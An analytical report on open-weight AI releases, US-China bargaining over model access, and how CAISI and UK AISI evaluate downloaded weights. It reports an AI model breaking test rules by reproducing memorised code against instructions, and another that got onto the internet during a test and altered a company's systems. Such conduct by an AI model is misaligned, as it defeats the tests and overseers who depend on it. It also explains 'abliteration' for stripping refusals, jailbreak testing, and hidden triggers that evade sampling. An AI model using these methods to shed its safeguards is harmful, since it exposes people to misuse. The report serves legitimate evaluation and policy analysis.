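# Open-weight AI releases and what rival states can still demand: published models, unreleased models and bargaining leverage

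## Published weights, kinds of model access and reciprocity

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Most of China's leading AI developers publish weights. The strongest American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and outsiders can use the model only through a hosted service, if at all. Businesses care about the difference because it affects what they pay and who holds their data. Governments have a further reason to care, since a rival state's testing agency can download a published model without a treaty or an invitation.

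In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without needing the company's agreement. According to CAISI (2026), its staff ran the model on cloud-based graphics processors and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own reported scores to rule out a faulty set-up. They also gave the model a software-engineering test that CAISI had built and kept private.

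A Chinese agency cannot do the same with the best American models. OpenAI and Anthropic offer those only through their own services, as News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* points out. The agency could download the weaker models that some American companies publish, but it would learn about the strongest ones only what their owners chose to show it. If the two governments negotiated access to each other's models, Washington would have little reason to offer anything for weights it can already download. Beijing might reply that the Americans have received a great deal and given little back. Both positions depend on what a download contains and on who, if anyone, gave it.

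### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. Training gradually adjusts them over a large body of text until the probabilities become useful, and the result is a set of files. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, of which some 104 billion are active at a time, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A government agency could run a model that large, but it would need powerful hardware. Smaller models need less. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two Apple desktop computers can hold its 816-billion-weight model.

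Publication is also hard to undo. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of US-China technology relations, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a model after release would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

Published weights usually come with a licence. Moonshot's lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, Metro Libre reports, and very large products must display the model's name. Meta attaches limited commercial terms to Muse Spark Open. Conditions like Moonshot's apply to businesses, so they would not affect a state laboratory that wants to test a model and has no customers or revenue.

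People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what developers have released. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note a common view that true open-source AI would also require the training data and training code. Few developers release both. Luong (2026) makes the same distinction in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, and adds that most of the models she describes as open are only open-weight.

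People who download a model normally don't get the training text, the training code or the details of preprocessing, meaning the decisions about which documents to discard, which duplicates to remove and how much of each kind of material to keep. Without these, some safety claims are hard to check. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba and Tencent had also reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. With the weights, an American evaluator can test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro writes an attack, but cannot open the training set to check what Moonshot removed.

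### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Much testing needs only black-box access, which means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security compared how well seven models found flaws it had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that each model drove the same system of four software agents through the same 100 leads, and that the company counted the flaws each one found. The method worked on the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, just as it did on the two Chinese open-weight models.

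The weakness of this arrangement is that whoever hosts the model can see the test questions, change the model from one day to the next, and cut off the evaluator. Evaluators may also need to take care to identify which model they are testing. A Security reached DeepSeek's model through outside providers, and it had to send all its requests to a single provider after earlier runs elsewhere suffered heavy "fallback", where a service passes requests to a substitute.

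Grey-box access adds some of the internals or some of the controls. The developer might reveal token probabilities, which would let an evaluator see how close a model came to answering a dangerous request that it refused. A refusal with a 99% probability is more reassuring than one with 55%. Or the developer might let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The evaluator could upload a few hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests and test whether the model still refuses them. All of this still happens on the developer's computers, and the developer decides which examples to accept.

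White-box access means having the weights themselves. The evaluator can record the intermediate numbers inside the model as it works on a prompt, change them and see what happens to the answer, or retrain the model with nobody watching. One use is to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do when it no longer refuses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, now called Z.ai, at a few thousand dollars of computing. If that is right, an attacker could also remove them for that amount.

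Evaluators with white-box access don't have to use all of it. CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro consists of test scores and running costs, which an evaluator can measure from inputs and outputs alone. Because it had the weights, CAISI chose the hardware and settings itself and could run its private test without giving DeepSeek the questions.

### Who publishes and who does not

As of December 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi all publish weights. DeepSeek has released V4 Pro and a later, lighter model, V4.1 Flash. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews and after warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring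 Chinese model on a widely used index in late November, so by that measure anyone can download the best model that China offers the public. It scored 47 points, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in the comparison that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites.

Alibaba releases the weights of some models but keeps its best one closed. It launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an earlier and smaller model, is open. Alibaba has promised smaller versions of the new series. Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was also keeping its top models closed when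 Webster surveyed the field in July 2026. Baidu has moved the other way. Its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

American companies also publish some models and withhold others, but their strongest models are all closed. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said that the company generally does not release its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports. He also said that he expects developers in China to use the open model. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, which Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) announced,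 but keeps its flagships closed. Anthropic publishes none of its weights. The French company Mistral has published several models, including Mistral Large 3, one of only two non-Chinese entries among the 25 top-scoring open models that Meinhardt and colleagues listed in December 2025. It has since released a trillion-parameter successor, Large 4, to compete with the Chinese releases.

Calling China the publishing state and the United States the closed state is convenient, and accurate enough for the leading models. But these labels describe companies' choices, and some companies in each country have chosen differently.

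### Unreleased models

An unreleased model is one that a developer is training, testing or using internally and has not offered to the public. Outsiders ordinarily cannot query it, unlike a closed model, which millions of people may use every day through a hosted service.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of an unreleased model. OpenAI built it as an upgrade to its flagship but abandoned the planned release in September 2026 because the model frequently ignored instructions, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches cheaper AI model, after scrapping one deemed unsafe* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a borderline case. Only selected organisations may use it, for defensive security work, so it is effectively unreleased for a Chinese agency.

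Developers that publish weights also have unreleased models. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and Moonshot published them that day. The model was closed for those twelve days, and before that it was unreleased for a period whose length only Moonshot knows. The holding period, from a working model to published weights, includes both stages, but outsiders could see only the second.

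Moonshot reports that the published Kimi model solves 81% of the problems on a difficult cybersecurity test, while a version without the restrictions solves 90.5%. If those figures are right, Moonshot has at some point had a model that was better at this work than the one it published, and downloading the published weights does not give an American agency that version.

### Reciprocity, and whether anyone has conceded anything

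Reciprocity is the principle that what one side gives should be matched by what it receives. It is easy to apply when both sides trade the same thing, such as tariff cuts. Access to AI models can be measured in several ways, and whether the exchange is balanced depends on the measure. America and China have both released open-weight models, so an agency in Beijing can download Muse Spark Open as freely as one in Washington can download Kimi. The exchange heavily favours America if the measure is white-box access to the best model on public offer. Neither country has given the other any access to unreleased models through what it has published.

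The claim that China has "already conceded" access to its models is an interpretation that needs testing. Chinese companies published these weights to the whole world, and no government granted the access to a rival. CAISI got DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same terms as any start-up or student, and the United States promised nothing in return. In the United States, too, companies largely decide whether to publish their models. Luong attributes the closed American models to commercial incentives, since firms guard their training know-how as trade secrets. Webster adds that because the leading American developers do not try to publish their best models, nobody can observe whether Washington would stop them.

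The House committees would dispute part of this. They call open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state policy and state capital, and they cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Chinese officials have encouraged a similar reading in warmer language. The World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator co-hosts, made open source a key theme in November 2026. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports the message that open source "reflects the magnanimity of traditional Chinese culture".

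State support for Chinese open models doesn't make their release a concession. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that the government contributed substantially to the models' success but was not its only cause. The committees, writing to persuade Congress to act, say Beijing seeks market share and lasting foreign dependence. If that is the motive, China expects to benefit from adoption itself, and Washington owes it nothing further. Describing the releases as magnanimous comes closer to claiming a favour, but a gift to everyone is an odd basis for demanding something in return from one recipient.

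The narrower claim that the Chinese state has contributed by permitting open releases still holds. Webster points out that Beijing has the regulatory power to limit them and, as of July, had not used it, which suggests that officials did not find them dangerous enough to block. That permission could end, and in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export rules that could restrict the overseas deployment of models it deems "world-leading".

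## What a rival state can learn from published weights

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. About three weeks later, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes how the agency tested the model. It is a useful record of what a foreign government can do with downloaded weights and of what CAISI chose not to do.

### Running the model

As with V4 Pro, CAISI ran downloaded weights on cloud servers it controlled, without sending requests to Z.ai or any other company hosting the model. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A hosting company can filter questions and answers, or add instructions that the user never sees. An outside tester who gets a refusal may have no easy way to tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

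CAISI looked for political censorship in DeepSeek's 2025 models by running downloaded copies with no DeepSeek filter in front of them. V3.1 went along with misleading Communist Party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. American models did so in 2 to 3% of cases. Without a filter, the slant had to come from the model itself, so a foreign company that installed V3.1 on its own servers would get it too.

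An evaluator that runs a model itself also knows which version it is testing. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits, which needs about half the memory of the 16-bit version it could have used. It picked the smaller version because Z.ai seemed to be serving that one to customers, though CAISI could only infer this.

The download reveals the design as well, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its parts fit together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card published with the weights of K3.1's predecessor, gives the sizes of the model's layers and lists 896 "experts" (sub-networks), of which the model selects 16 for each token. Rival engineers can use these details to estimate what the model costs to run, and can copy any of the design ideas. A closed developer can keep all of this private.

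### Repeating the developer's tests and adding private ones

Before running new tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI repeated two for which Z.ai had reported results, GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and a 2026 mathematics competition. This checked the set-up, as CAISI had done with V4 Pro, and also tested whether storing the weights in 8 bits had made the model perform worse. Small choices in the set-up can change scores. For its own mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

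If an evaluator reproduces a developer's score, the developer probably reported it honestly, but may still have chosen flattering tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, but it reached a different conclusion because it used a different set of tests.

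V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, roughly level with GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. It was much further behind on three other tests. CAISI's private PortBench uses hidden checks to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders have seen, V4 Pro scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. On a collection of hacking challenges, they scored 32%, 46% and 71% respectively.

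Private tests are useful because a model may score well on public questions by remembering answers from its training data. CAISI also says it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well. The pattern is similar for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai placed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own uncontaminated software-engineering test, it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

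### How CAISI turns scores into months

To say that a model is eight months behind, CAISI has to combine many test scores into one measure of ability. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j gets a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is 1 higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is 1 lower, about 27%. CAISI starts with a large table of which models solved which tasks, then computes the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high θ. The method also works when some results are missing. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used those results to estimate its score on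 the full set.

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To estimate the lag, CAISI plots ability against release date and finds when American models reached V4 Pro's level.

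The weakness of this method is that it gives each model a single ability. V4 Pro is close to the best American models in mathematics but far behind them in hacking, and the formula places it somewhere in between, depending on how much each subject counts. For V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. That is reasonable, but a government worried mostly about cyberattacks would weight them differently and get a different number of months.

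CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 deals with this partly by estimating cyber ability separately. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it, in December 2025, but its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released only four months before it.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

In July 2026 CAISI and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 without downloading it. Moonshot had launched the model but had not yet posted the weights when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The institutes said, without giving details, that "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup" had limited them to a selective set of cyber tests.

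One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. The zero does not prove that Kimi K3 can't do this, because a model that could do it on 5% of such tasks would still score zero about one time in eight.

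The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

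UK AISI and CAISI also put Kimi K3 on the ability scale, but they had to estimate its cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than that of the other models, which were given more tests. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report that month, so a difference of two or three points between models probably means little.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the joint test, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. UK AISI had said that after the release it would test the model on the same basis as other open-weight models. Neither institute appears to have published a fuller evaluation since, and the 12 August version of the joint assessment still describes the results as preliminary.

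### How far behind the Chinese models are

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures lag more simply. The institute looks for an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counts the months between their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws or breaking encryption, and allowed five attempts at each. It also used the 32-step network attack.

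CAISI has also estimated GLM-5.3's lag in cyber, at around four months according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The table below compares these estimates, with CAISI's lags for GLM-5.2 calculated from release dates.

| Evaluator | Model | What the tests covered | Lag behind leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
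| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Software, science, mathematics and cyber | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, according to The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |

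The two governments' figures range from four to eight months, but most of that spread comes from differences in what the evaluators tested. On GLM-5.2's cyber skills, CAISI and UK AISI both arrived at four months, using different methods and partly different tests. Both Chinese models did worse on the long network attack than on short tasks. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

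The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a looser estimate of 3 to 12 months for the general lag, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Findings on the trend also differ. UK AISI found that the cyber lag, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interprets CAISI's data across all subjects as showing a widening gap, and cites an index from the company Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly steady one. The UK finding covers only cyber, so it could be consistent with either of the others.

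A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the cyber ability of a leading American model from February. But American models had improved sharply in April, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. A four-month lag at a time of slow progress would have meant a much smaller difference.

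UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly did so by one measure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that nobody can now assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cyber. The estimates of about four months are consistent with that, but they do not mean that the gap has closed. The Straits Times reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

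Price also affects what attackers could do. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone using V4 Pro could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would not help if V4 Pro always gets stuck at the same step, but they could help a lot if success depends partly on luck.

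### Removing refusals and retraining

In its published work on GLM-5.2, as on V4 Pro, CAISI did less than white-box access allows. All the published tests of GLM-5.2 left the model's trained refusals in place, and CAISI says its safeguard results are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

How much this omission matters depends on the subject. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks that involved building an attack, so removing its refusals would probably have added little to its score on those tasks. Biology is different because GLM-5.2 left some sensitive questions unanswered, although it answered them more often than the American models did. CAISI's biology test recorded only whether the model complied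 and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show how much dangerous biological knowledge the model contains.

An evaluator can start with "abliteration", a method of removing a model's refusals. The evaluator runs the model on some prompts that it refuses and some that it answers, records the numbers it computes internally, and averages them for each group. The difference between the two averages shows which internal pattern goes with refusing. The evaluator then edits the weights so that the model can hardly produce that pattern. Users of an ordinary hosted service can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internal numbers or weights.

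Anthropic tried it on GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that the refusals weakened while the model still did most of its normal work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but anyone who doubts the result can download GLM-5.3 and try the same thing.

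Retraining could make a bigger difference. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the stage after a model learns from its main body of text. Z.ai says that cyber ability grew faster than it expected, and that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of building attacks. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found more than a doubling in an evaluation published on 30 October.

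CAISI therefore measured GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had trained it by June, and the same base was capable of much more. A foreign state could try to improve the published weights in the same way, though it might do worse without Z.ai's data and methods. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. That seems fair if the extra effort means better prompts and tools, but the underestimate may be larger for a state willing to pay for serious retraining.

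### Why the weights cannot prove that a model is safe

An evaluator with the weights can also study the model's internal activity. It might train a small classifier to detect when the model recognises that it is being tested, or search for inputs that push the model towards a harmful answer. UK AISI says some of its model transparency research needs weights for similar reasons. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains no such work.

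A government cannot check a Chinese model for hidden behaviours by trying every possible prompt, because there are far too many. The model might, for example, write insecure code when a prompt mentions a particular defence contractor. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵² possible prompts only ten tokens long, and the model accepts prompts of up to a million tokens.

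Sampling helps with behaviours that turn up at random. If an evaluator tries n randomly chosen prompts and sees no bad behaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/n. After a million clean results, the rate is probably below three in a million. But someone who planted a trigger would choose a phrase that testers were unlikely to use, so clean results would not rule one out.

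Even without a planted trigger, evaluators can miss behaviour by testing under the wrong conditions. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English. A tester who worked only in English would have thought it fairly uncensored. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly got the right answers by reproducing code from memory after explicit instructions not to. The firm warned that tests that record only success could overlook this kind of rule-breaking.

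Inspecting the weights can help a rival state look for hidden behaviour, but it can't show that there is none. In ordinary software, a reviewer may find a suspicious instruction in the source code. A model instead consists of billions or trillions of numbers, each of which may affect many behaviours, and nobody has a method for turning them into a full list of what the model would do. If an evaluator finds no hidden behaviour, its tools may have missed it. Finding one is much more conclusive, because other governments can download the same weights and check the finding.

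A rival state also can't tell for certain from the weights how a developer made the model. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. The Decoder argues that the test scores fit the accusation, because Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at cyberattacks, and Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of any answers Moonshot collected. That is plausible, but the scores would look similar if Moonshot had done less of the post-training that made GLM-5.3 better at cyberattacks.

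### Whether the results are fair

China could object that some of the tests are private. Outsiders can't read the PortBench questions to judge whether they are fair, and CAISI can't publish them without spoiling the test. The questions are also better protected from Z.ai and DeepSeek than from OpenAI and Anthropic, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers but had to send its questions to American companies' services to test their models. If an American company had trained on the questions, its scores would be too high. There is no evidence that any has, and the hidden checks that decide the score need not leave CAISI. The Chinese models also trail on public tests such as ExploitBench, so the finding that they lag doesn't depend on the private ones.

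Another objection is that the tester works for a rival government. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder says that CAISI likely has its own political agenda. In the Chinese translation of the CNAS report, which 虎嗅网 republished, the editors similarly warned readers that the report reflected an American way of thinking and did not represent objective fact.

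But not all of CAISI's findings have suited that message. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but by April 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and probably harder to hijack than the others. UK AISI agreed with CAISI about GLM-5.2's cyber lag, which adds some support, though Britain is an American ally. The best answer to suspicion is that a Chinese laboratory can download GLM-5.2, run the public tests with CAISI's published settings, and compare the scores.

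A Chinese evaluator could not check the American scores on the same terms. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (the filters around the model) switched off, but left the models' own trained refusals in place. CAISI is the American industry's main government contact for testing, and no Chinese agency has an equivalent position. A public account would give a Chinese evaluator at most a version with the filters on. If GPT-5.5 then failed to build an attack, the evaluator might not know whether the model lacked the skill or a filter had stopped it.

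## What published weights do not show about unreleased models

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, Z.ai was probably already working on GLM-5.3, which came out in August and was much better at building attacks. CAISI had all of GLM-5.2's weights but could not have worked out from them how far Z.ai had got with GLM-5.3.

### What a release leaves out

The biggest thing published weights leave out is any newer model that the developer is training or using in-house. Companies typically use their best systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A rival state wants to know about these systems because it may face them, or something like them, soon after it finishes studying the published model. They can also speed up later work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal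 use "upstream" of public products, because a company that uses its best model for AI research is affecting what future models will be like and when they will arrive, in ways outsiders can't see.

A developer may also publish one version of a model and keep a better one. Moonshot, for example, says its unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at cybersecurity than the published one. The difference could be much larger if the published version is a smaller copy of the unreleased one. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that companies would train a large base model, keep it to themselves, and distil it into smaller models for customers. If a company published only one of these smaller models, a rival could study it thoroughly and still not know how good the large one was.

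Staff at AI companies may also have "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product. A rival would want to test these variants because a government's own hackers would presumably prefer them. An agency with published weights can make a rough equivalent by removing the refusals, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, but it can't do this with a closed model. The modified model may be weaker than the developer's own variant, since removing refusals can damage other skills and doesn't restore knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints in general, but presents this as speculation because outsiders know little about those systems.

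Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator who could compare checkpoints from before and after safety training might see whether the developer had removed a dangerous skill or only taught the model to refuse. Earlier versions also matter after an accident. Because of a testing firm's configuration error, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. An investigator could look for the same behaviour in version 1.2, but not finding it might only mean that Meta had fixed the problem.

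The training data and code normally stay with the developer too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that data was almost half of the model, and that half of his core researchers were labelling it. The remarks come from a leaked transcript, translated in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine (OKdiario, *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*). If Liang did say this and was right, a rival that has DeepSeek's weights still lacks much of what it would need to copy the company's methods or predict its next model.

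Published weights also do not show how anyone is using them. A state could run thousands of copies of a model to write propaganda or attack computer networks, and a foreign agency with the same files would see no sign of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that checking public AI products through websites and programming interfaces would miss disinformation farms, cyberattack operations and unsafe research that a developer or state hides. It adds that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and fake the answers, and that a model's behaviour may not reveal its training history. Downloading the weights largely prevents faked answers, because the evaluator runs the model itself, but it does not help detect secret deployments.

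Those deployments could be large and cheap. At UK AISI's estimate of $1.19 a run, 10,000 attempts at its simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $12,000. A developer can also get better results from the same weights by using more computing power on each task. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for companies to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to running internally deployed models.

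### Why a published model sets only a minimum

A developer keeps a copy of whatever it publishes, so its best model must be at least as good as its best published one. Let M be the ability that an outside evaluator measures in the published model, P the model's true ability, and B the ability of the best model the developer has. If the testing is sound, then

M ≤ P ≤ B.

A published model's measured capability is below its actual capability when the evaluator fails to get the best out of it, as UK AISI thinks it slightly does. The measurement could also be too high if the model had memorised the answers. The published model's actual capability is below that of the developer's best model by whatever the developer is holding back. Better testing makes the measurement of the published model more accurate, but it doesn't change the gap between that model and the developer's best.

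Published weights give a lower bound on what the developer has. A rival should raise its estimate of a company that publishes a surprisingly strong model, but it learns much less from a weak one, because the company may have kept something better.

An upper bound, meaning a level that B is unlikely to exceed, must come from evidence about the developer. The number of chips it has limits how much computing it can use for training, and the size and skills of its staff limit how many large projects it can run at once. An intelligence agency might also find out about a particular training run directly. Baker and colleagues propose that states account for all large-scale AI computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months, so that none remains for a hidden model. That would need an agreement, whereas a state acting alone has to rely on spies, satellite images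 and public statements by the developer's staff.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between a rule that a state must share a specified model and a rule that it must share its best one. The second requires proof that the shared model outperforms all of the developer's other models. Publishing the specified model's weights would satisfy the first rule without providing that proof.

### Estimating the gap from the holding period

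If outsiders knew a developer's holding period, they could estimate how far its best model was ahead of its published one. A convenient scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score per model. Suppose that a developer's best model improves steadily by 15 points a year, and that the developer publishes each model h months after finishing it. On publication day it has had h months to make something better, so the hidden gap is about

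15 × h / 12 points.

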